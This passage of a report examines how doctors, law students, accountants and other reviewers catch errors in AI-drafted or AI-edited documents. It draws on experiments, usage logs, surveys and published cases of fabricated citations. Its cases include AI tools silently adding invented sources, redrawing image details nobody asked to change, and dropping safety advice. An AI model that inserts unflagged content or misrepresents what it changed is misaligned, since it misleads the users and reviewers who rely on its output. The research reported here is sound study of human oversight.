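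To go unnoticed, a change also has to be believable. TecnoAndroid describes a police report that AI wrote from an officer's body camera recording. The report said the officer had turned into a frog; *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Readers notice a mistake like that at once, but a stop sign in place of a yield sign and 48.1 in place of 41.8 are both easy to believe.

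The researchers planted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an assistant's own errors affect memory. In a separate test, they had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of the two videos. The summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short animations are too few to give a general error rate. But if most errors are omissions, as they were here, a reviewer who relies on memory would have to recall facts missing from the text.

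The order of reading also matters. According to the Czech article, people who read a faulty summary before returning to the original record may already remember the record differently. Most of the people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed worked in roughly that order, opening the source material only after the AI's draft had appeared. Reviewers can compare the two versions without relying on memory if both are on the screen.

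Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Memory Gap* that users also misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A controller who intends to check only the assistant's sentences therefore needs a record of which ones they are, like the highlighting on InkSync's audit screen.

To catch some alterations, a reviewer relies on knowing what they meant to say, but that can change too. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Many did not notice that the suggestions were biased. An author who has come to agree with the text is unlikely to object that an edit has shifted its meaning.

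### An experiment that would test the controller's case

None of these experiments altered a figure in a document that the participant had written, so none of them measures how often the controller would catch 48.1. An experiment that did could work as follows:

1. Finance staff each write a short report from a set of accounts, so that they know the material and have a draft of their own.
2. They ask an assistant to tighten the prose. Software confirms that the edited version has the right figures and then, in some of the reports, changes one of them.
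3. Each person reviews the edited report and approves it as they would at work. The instructions don't mention errors.
4. The software records whether they open the old draft, look up a figure and correct the altered one.
5. The researchers reveal every planted error at the end and remove any that remain.

Recording each action would show at which step reviews fail. The researchers would randomly assign people to groups. One group would receive only the edited report, and another would also receive a redline. A third would receive the same report as the first but believe that a colleague had edited it. If the third group caught more altered figures than the first, that would mean people trust the assistant more than they trust a colleague.

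The experiment would not have to be very large. To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

reports with an altered figure. If reviewers catch 25% of altered figures without a redline and 50% with one, n is about 55. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 25% to 35%, would take about 325 per group.

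Making errors as rare as they are at work would be much harder. If only one report in 20 contained an altered figure, the researchers would need 1,100 reports per group to get 55 with an error. They also couldn't give a few people hundreds of reports each in quick succession, because anyone who caught one altered figure would probably look harder for the next.

A large company could get around this by planting errors in its normal workload over many months, as researchers did with the mammograms described earlier. It would learn how its staff review documents when they are busy, expect no errors and believe the documents are real.

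## How doctors, lawyers and accountants review AI output

Most participants in the experiments above reviewed text that nobody was going to use, often on subjects they knew little about. A doctor who signs a patient's note knows the subject and is responsible for the note's contents. If expertise and responsibility make review reliable, doctors should let few errors through. The best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals often keep both the draft and the signed version of a document. Less comes from law, and very little from accounting.

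### Dictated medical notes

One widely repeated figure suggests that doctors review very well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated at two American health systems in 2016. The software transcribed speech without summarising it. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

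A professional transcriptionist edited the software's draft of each note, and then the doctor read and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version of the note with it.

| Version of the notes | All errors | Wrong numbers | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 214 | 468 | 63.6% |
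| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 12 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 10 | 21 | 7.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists. They removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed 49% of the remaining ones. The gap was wider for wrong numbers, such as a 17-year-old patient's age recorded as 70. Transcriptionists removed 202 of these 214 errors, and doctors removed two of the remaining 12. These figures are net of any errors the reviewers added.

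The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. The raw text contained obvious mistakes, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the doctor had said "follow up in 3 to 5 d". By the time the doctors saw the notes, only about one significant error remained for every five notes, and those errors were probably the hardest to spot. But the doctors had dictated the notes themselves and knew the patients.

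The two reviewers also had different jobs. The transcriptionist's main task was to check the text, and the recording was available for comparison. The doctor had patients to see and probably read the text without listening to the recording. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and the average wait was four and a half days, so many doctors no longer had the dictation fresh in their minds when they signed.

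Some doctors seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank for the doctor to fill in. These blanks are much easier to see than a wrong figure, yet sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

Both reviewers could also miss an omission. One doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The signed note therefore called for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain, and nothing in the sentence looked wrong.

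Even the researchers' own annotators missed errors. In a sample of 33 notes, two trained annotators found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words.

The 7.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to current AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft a note that usually only the doctor reviews. If the doctors in 2016 had received the raw text and removed the same 49% of significant errors, about 240 would have remained instead of 21. They would probably have removed a larger share, because the raw errors were more obvious, but the study did not test doctors working alone.

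AI scribes also make different errors from dictation software. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. Nearly half of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Because the errors are sparse and the text is fluent, reviewing these notes is more like what the doctors did in 2016 than what the transcriptionists did.

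### Emergency discharge notes

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who reviewed AI drafts without a transcriptionist. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases. An hour after finishing, they received the cases again in a different order, this time with a language model's draft to edit. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

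The researchers checked the 50 drafts and found invented content in one, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in.

Five of the six physicians caught the error. This detection rate of 83% is higher than most in the earlier experiments, but with only six responses to a single error, the true rate for such an error could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The physicians had also written their own note on the same patient earlier in the session, so they had already studied the record.

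Six other drafts left something out. Of the 36 notes that the physicians had written without AI for those cases, 21 (58%) lacked the same item. Song and colleagues suggest that the missing details weren't critical to safety. That may be right, but the physicians who wrote the other 15 notes thought the item worth including. The researchers don't report how often physicians restored the missing items while editing the drafts, so the audit gives no detection rate for omissions.

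Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| Type of note | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 |
| Unedited AI draft | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| AI draft edited by a physician | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 |

The edited notes were more concise than the drafts but scored slightly lower for completeness and correctness. The raters often disagreed about correctness, and they saw each draft six times, once for each physician. When the researchers counted only the ratings from the first viewing, conciseness was the only significant difference. Still, a reviewer who shortens a good draft can remove something useful, so many edits don't show that a review was effective.

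### Experience and wrong advice

One inexperienced physician's mistake is weak evidence about the value of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each image and led the radiologists to believe it came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

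| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because radiologists working without suggestions might also have scored lower than the first column.

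Rating a mammogram also takes judgment, and the radiologists had no correct answer to look up. The controller in the quarterly report example can open the ledger to see whether revenue was 41.8 or 48.1 million. Experience matters less for that check, as long as the controller does it.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

Clinicians make substantial changes to AI drafts in everyday practice. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with finished notes from 200 patient visits at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Software located the changes, and eight people sorted the 713 edited passages into one or more categories by what had changed.

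These clinicians edited clinical content as well as wording. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and of tone or certainty (7.2%) were less common. One clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or replaced "due to" with "likely due to".

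However, the study can't show how many errors clinicians missed. The researchers excluded every draft that a clinician signed unchanged. They didn't have recordings of the visits and didn't check whether the final notes were correct. Some edits presumably fixed mistakes, while others added details that nobody had mentioned aloud. Even a note with many good edits could still contain an error, such as a wrong dose.

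Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital about how much they check AI output. Of these, 56 used AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. These users said they checked, on average, 70% of the output line by line before adding it to a patient's record.

The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. In the InkSync experiment, software counted the checks, and participants started only about one for every three suggested edits.

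Of the 56 regular users, 36 had come across an AI error that could have affected a patient. Users who trusted AI more tended to check less of its output, with a modest correlation of −0.31. The direction of the effect is unclear. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who rarely check will also find few errors and so have little reason to lose trust. If so, the false belief in a low error rate described in Lijo's model of over-trust could last a long time.

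### Draft replies to patients

Some hospitals' record systems also draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians can edit a draft or write their own reply instead. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports, from activity logs, that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used the drafts 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

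A clinician who ignores a draft avoids any errors in it, but this doesn't show that they noticed one. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Style also mattered, as doctors preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A low usage rate can therefore result from unnecessary or overlong drafts as well as from careful review.

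The rate also depends on what counts as use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

When doctors do start from a draft, the draft influences what they write. In a study that Mass General Brigham described in 2024, replies that doctors edited from GPT-4 drafts were more like those drafts than like replies doctors wrote themselves. In Song's experiment, most of the notes that doctors edited were also closer to the draft than to the doctors' own earlier notes.

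This can be dangerous when the draft leaves something out. According to Mass General Brigham, 7.1% of the GPT-4 drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, most often because they lacked advice to get medical help urgently. A doctor who corrects the wording of such a draft may not think to add that advice.

Dartmouth researchers found a similar gap when they analysed 146,000 message conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft said she might need to adjust her diet. The doctor deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft contained no obvious mistake, so the doctor had to think about the patient's problem independently to see what was missing.

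Reviewing AI drafts takes time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of 122 physicians, linked drafts to longer reading times and longer replies, but found no change in the time spent replying. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth team, thinks editing 75% of a draft may take more effort than writing from scratch, and guesses that doctors would need to edit less than 30% to gain much. His team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

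### Court staff and default judgments

The clearest evidence that people can catch AI errors comes from a legal experiment on default judgments. A court issues a default judgment in favour of the person who sued when the other side never responded, but it must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year in debt cases. Its research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each request, although a case has about 55 pages and more than a dozen requirements.

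Training and responsibility did not prevent mistakes when a court reviewed requests for default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none of the 92 on any of the grounds the researchers examined.

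The researchers then built an assistant to help with the checks. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out relevant quotes and tables from the case file. Software checks that each one appears in the file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation, with links to the pages it relied on.

To test it, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups used the same checklist of seven requirements.

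Average accuracy rose from about 88% without the assistant to 94% with it. Average time per requirement fell 26%, from roughly 49 seconds to 37. The next table shows how many defects each group found, calculated from the paper's detection rates. The other two requirements had no defects in these cases.

| Requirement | Defects present | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
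| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67** | **75** |

The detection rate therefore rose from 75% to 84%, and six of the eight additional finds came from a single requirement. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, where a student rejected something that was in order. By the same kind of calculation, these fell from about 144 to 76. False alarms matter to a court because they can block valid claims.

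### Why the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes

The assistant was about 93% accurate, so it gave a wrong recommendation in roughly 104 of the 1,428 decisions that students made with its help. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of these errors. Students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that an unaided student had judged correctly, but more often a correct recommendation prevented a mistake.

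The students who had the assistant made about 90 wrong decisions. If they caught more than half of its 104 mistakes, fewer than 52 of those decisions can have come from following it. In the others, roughly 40 or more, they must have used their own judgment and overruled a correct recommendation.

The task itself probably helped them. Each decision was a narrow question with two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation left only the right one. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the correct answer themselves, and most failed.

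The evidence was also easy to reach. If the assistant gave a date for the last payment, the student could compare it with the quoted sentence and open the page the quote came from. The assistant saved the most time, about 30% or more, on four requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools work best where checking an answer is faster than finding one.

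In an experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because highlighting keeps readers in the original document, whereas a summary makes the original easy to skip.

Finally, the students had to decide on every requirement, whereas someone reading a finished report for plausibility has to become suspicious of something before checking it. The equivalent for the quarterly report would be to show the reviewer each of the 300 figures beside its ledger entry and ask whether they match.

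The experiment can't show how much each feature contributed. Both groups had the checklist, so the results show only that cited recommendations helped people who were also using a checklist. The checklist and the longer time limit may explain why even students without the recommendations found eight of 11 serious defects, although the court's lawyers had let such cases through.

Quotes are also limited because they don't show what the assistant overlooked. Both groups found only three of the six defects in the ownership records, a requirement that takes more reasoning than searching to check. With only six defects, that result could be due to chance.

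The controller has to find errors that an assistant introduced while editing a report, but people wrote the court documents, and the assistant there only helped to check them. The students also worked for a single session, and their habits might change over months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

### Accountants and auditors

Accounting has no comparable measurement. None of the studies below reports what share of the wrong figures in an AI-edited financial document accountants catch.

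The most relevant research so far is by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, who studied companies that use AI accounting software. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff more often accepted its output, even when the software marked it as uncertain, and they gained less from using the software. This resembles the results for radiologists, although the accountants were processing transactions, not reviewing reports.

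The senior accountants' approach depends on a useful warning, and an accidental alteration usually comes without one. An experienced accountant who checks only the marked items would miss it as easily as a junior would.

The companies had also chosen to use AI, so they may differ from others in ways that affect the results. To deal with this, Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, registered an experiment with about 300 accountants, who would do tasks such as sorting transactions and reconciling accounts, some with AI and some without. The planned outcomes include errors, so the results could provide the first accuracy figures from a randomised comparison. However, counting errors in the finished work would not by itself show how many AI mistakes the accountants had noticed.

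Auditors can also be too sceptical. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on how auditors use specialists' advice that draws on AI. Auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate became defensive and gave good advice too little weight. The researchers tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise would help these auditors judge the advice more objectively. Making reviewers more suspicious of AI is therefore not enough, because they may reject correct work along with the errors.

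Other auditing research has surveyed opinions or is still being planned. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* reports a survey of experienced auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany. Their AI tool links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure requirements, much as the court assistant links its recommendations to the case file. The survey covered the auditors' opinions of the tool but did not measure how many errors they caught with it.

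In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who hand work to AI will feel less motivated and that their judgment will suffer as a result. They propose two experiments, one of which would measure how well auditors perform a task after AI has automated an earlier one. If the prediction is right, an accountant might review the 300 figures less carefully because the assistant had already done the more interesting writing.

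Some AI errors appear to escape review in finance departments. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes a survey of finance, audit and sustainability executives by Workiva, a reporting software company. In the survey, 84% were somewhat or very confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate even without human review. But 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company.

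These are executives' recollections, collected by a company that sells reporting software, and they don't show how many documents were affected. The 26% also counts only companies where an internal audit later found an error, so it leaves out any company that published wrong figures but never audited its AI-assisted reports.

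## Usage records, surveys and published mistakes

Nobody has measured how many wrong figures accountants catch in AI-edited reports, but there is other evidence from everyday work, often on a large scale. Companies that run assistants can examine what users type, researchers can survey workers about how carefully they read, and some errors become public after a document goes out. But because the errors were not planted, the total number is unknown.

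### Fact-checking in conversations with Claude

For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the assistant Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January, all with several exchanges. A version of Claude read each one and recorded whether the user had done any of 11 things, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact.

Users behaved differently in the 1,209 conversations (12.3%) in which Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a piece of work such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

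| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |

Users gave fuller instructions in the artifact conversations than in the others, but evaluated the results less. The gaps in evaluation are modest. At the rates seen in the other conversations, about 45 more of the 1,209 artifact conversations would have included fact-checking, and about 63 more would have included a remark about missing context. With samples this large, the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

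Lack of interest in the work doesn't seem to explain the gaps either. Across the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning as those without refinement. The artifact conversations had more refinement than the others but fewer challenges.

Anthropic suggests that people may see less need to question work that looks finished, which would fit Atlassian's experiment with polished proposals. But it also notes that facts may matter less in some of these tasks. Someone who asks for a web page with a blue button has few facts to check. The comparison groups documents with code and interactive tools, so the gap for documents alone could be larger, smaller or absent.

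The biggest limitation is that Anthropic can't see what people do outside the chat. The controller might download the tightened report, run a redline against the old draft and find 48.1 without sending Claude another message. In Anthropic's data, that review would look the same as no review. (The logs of clinicians' edits had a similar gap, because they recorded changes to a note but not the reading behind them.) People also have more reason to leave the chat when they have an artifact, since they can run a program or send a document to a colleague. If they moved their checking elsewhere, the recorded rate would fall even though they checked as much as before.

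The comparison also can't show that producing a document makes people less careful. Users chose what to ask for, and those who wanted documents may have had different tasks, experience or deadlines from the rest. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same answer and randomly assigning each person to see it as chat text or as a formatted document.

The sample leaves out people who took Claude's first answer and left. Some of them may have checked nothing or done all their checking elsewhere. Anthropic also expects that its users in early 2026 were more comfortable with AI than the general population.

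### What workers report about their own checking

Surveys can cover checking that people do outside the chat, but the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *The AI Edit Effect* (Turquay, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 full-time American professionals. Smallpdf, which sells software for editing and signing documents, commissioned the survey, and the article recommends Smallpdf's product as part of the solution.

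About two-thirds of the respondents regularly used AI for work documents. Of these users, 29% said they did not fully review AI-written documents before sending them, and 20% had sent one that turned out to contain an error.

In finance, one in three admitted that they did not read such documents word for word. This is worse than the overall figure, but the sample is too small to show that finance staff are less careful than anyone else. Only 11% of the respondents worked in finance, banking or insurance. If the usual two-thirds of them were regular users, the result comes from about 74 people and has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

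People tend to overstate how careful they are, so 29% is more likely to be too low than too high. Respondents also had to give one answer for very different documents, so someone who skims a two-line email but studies every contract could reasonably answer either way.

The other 71% may be just as exposed to altered figures, since even someone who reads carefully to check that a document is plausible can miss them. The published results don't include how many people compared a document with its source.

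The 20% figure, like the 26% in Workiva's survey of executives, covers only errors that somebody later found. It is also a percentage of people rather than documents. Respondents produced an average of 4.5 AI-assisted documents a week, or more than 200 a year, and a person with one known error in that time counts the same as a person with ten.

Self-reports are better evidence about what respondents can observe directly and about their opinions. In the same survey, 29% said their organisation had no formal policy for reviewing AI-generated documents, and only 14% said it had a written one. Some respondents may not know their employer's rules, but they have little reason to misreport them, and a policy they have never heard of is unlikely to affect how they review. Similarly, 28% said they trusted AI-written documents more than those by junior colleagues, which is useful evidence about their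 attitudes but doesn't show how closely they check either kind.

### Consulting reports with invented sources

Outsiders found the errors in three published reports by large consulting firms. Anyone who reviewed the reports before publication had missed them.

| Report | Published | Errors made public | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, on Australian welfare rules (237 pages) | July 2025 | August 2025 | A university researcher |
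| Deloitte, on health care in Newfoundland and Labrador (526 pages) | May 2025 | November 2025 | A local news outlet |
| KPMG, on customer experience and AI | October 2025 | June 2026 | A company that sells a citation checker |

Deloitte wrote the first report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, at a cost of about $290,000. In *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Paoli (2025) recounts how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read a passage crediting Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book and thought it sounded preposterous.

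This plausibility reading worked because Rudge knew enough about the supposed author. Reviewers at Deloitte and the department probably did not, so they would have had to look the book up. The report also cited other works that don't exist and attributed words to a federal judge who never wrote them. Deloitte removed these passages, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund its final instalment.

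According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, journalists at the Independent, a news outlet that covers the province, found the errors in the Canadian report by checking its citations and speaking to researchers it named. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, told them that a paper listing her as an author did not exist. She had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Another cited article does not appear in the journal's database. Deloitte or the provincial government could have made the same checks before publication, without specialist knowledge of health care.

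Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them did not affect the findings. But the Independent found that the report used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so those conclusions need other evidence even if they are correct.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the 45 citations in KPMG's report were accurate. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had wrong titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for. It judged that 12 did, seven partly did and 14 did not.

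Some of these sources were real but had little to do with the claims they were cited for, so a reviewer who confirmed only that each source existed would have missed the problem. The report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents, although the release did not mention AI. In a source about the telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were people. One of the five accurate citations was to an article about the bank UBS that didn't describe the kind of AI in KPMG's case study.

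KPMG withdrew its study of agentic AI after several organisations disputed its claims about them. The Indian Express article *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* lists UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. Any of them could have corrected the case study about it in October 2025 if KPMG had sent it a draft.

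GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations or the claims, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and did not see KPMG's review process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed. KPMG's statement said it expected staff to use human oversight to validate content and verify sources. Either staff did not do this, or they did and missed dozens of faulty citations.

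### A ruler with scrambled numbers

In the consulting reports, AI apparently supplied false material during research or drafting. A photograph in the *New England Journal of Medicine* is closer to the controller's case, because the authors already had a correct original and wanted only to change its layout.

Futurism describes the photograph, which showed blackened material that doctors had removed from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had inhaled a lot of smoke. The two Beijing-based authors used an AI tool to move a ruler to the top of the picture. In the published version, the numbers on the ruler were in no sensible order, and the authors retracted the image and the case report.

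Ordinary image software can move a ruler by copying its pixels, which leaves its numbers intact. AI image tools often redraw what they move, so they can introduce errors into parts nobody asked them to change. The models in DELEGATE-52 had the same problem when they regenerated a whole document to make one edit.

Unlike the 48.1 in the quarterly report, the scrambled numbers were visibly wrong to anyone who read along the ruler. The authors should have caught the error first, since they had the original photograph. The journal's editors had the next chance to catch it, but they may have concentrated on the tissue, the subject of the article, and treated the ruler as background.

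The authors told Futurism that they had only moved the ruler and that this had disordered the numbers. They argued that the disorder showed good faith, since they could easily have used AI to tidy the scale. So they may have seen the wrong numbers before submitting and left them in, but they could also have thought of this explanation afterwards.

The journal requires authors to disclose any use of AI and any changes to images, but these authors said they had not known about its policy on image manipulation. Disclosure would have given the editors a reason to ask for the original image and compare the two, which would have been an example of category-based skepticism.

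### False references in medical papers

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of scientific papers, Fortune (2026) reports. One tool added a source that did not exist without flagging it, and Topaz submitted the paper without noticing. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the false citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

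This is the closest published match to the controller's situation. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years, was responsible for the paper and knew its subject, but still missed an inserted claim. It is less clear how much freedom the tool had, because Topaz also told CBS News that such errors arise when an author states a fact and asks AI for a citation. In that case the user has asked for a reference, though not a false one.

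The incident led Topaz to look for the same problem in other people's papers. In May 2026 Topaz and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet*, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of its text. It covered almost 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and worked as follows:

1. The researchers extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one entry in a database of medical research.
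2. Software compared the title in each reference with the title of the database entry.
3. A language model screened the mismatches and removed those that looked like abbreviations or formatting differences.
4. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in four large databases. If none of the databases contained a title, they counted the reference as fabricated.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, about one in every 24,000 references. In 2023, one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277.

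Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the system was right 91% of the time, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. The true number could be much higher, because the comparison left out references without an identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own.

Most of the affected papers (2,564 of the 2,810) had only one or two false references. In an interview for ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz attributed many of these to honest authors who had not checked the output of an AI tool. The audit could not determine causes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated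 references in total. This pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells low-quality or fraudulent papers. A paper mill has little reason to catch false references, so its papers are poor evidence about how well people review.

Honest reviewers would find these references hard to spot because they suited the topic, named real researchers and had believable dates. In one paper about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the audit could check were false, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject. CIDRAP also notes that about one in four references in medical articles contains an error, which the researchers take as confirmation that peer reviewers do not routinely check them. Authors and reviewers may each assume that the other has checked the references.

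Publishers were slow to act even after the errors were in print. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 papers with some response.

Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to be enough protection either. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, whose authors and reviewers belong to the field that builds these models. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

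False references are probably more common in some other fields than in medicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares *The Lancet*'s audit with another, which estimated that the 2025 rate on SSRN, a website for papers in the social sciences, business and law, was about seven times the rate in the medical archive. Papers on SSRN usually go online before peer review, which may explain some of the difference.

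Some false references come with other warning signs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that moderators at the preprint site arXiv rejected a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, even though arXiv doesn't check reference lists systematically. The moderators presumably noticed other faults in these manuscripts. A careful team's report with one altered figure wouldn't have other faults to alert a reader.

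### Court filings with invented cases

Court filings get more scrutiny than most documents, because the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and a judge must decide whether the arguments are sound. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the largest public list of AI errors in court, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

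*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. This included 462 for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think the total is large, all things considered.

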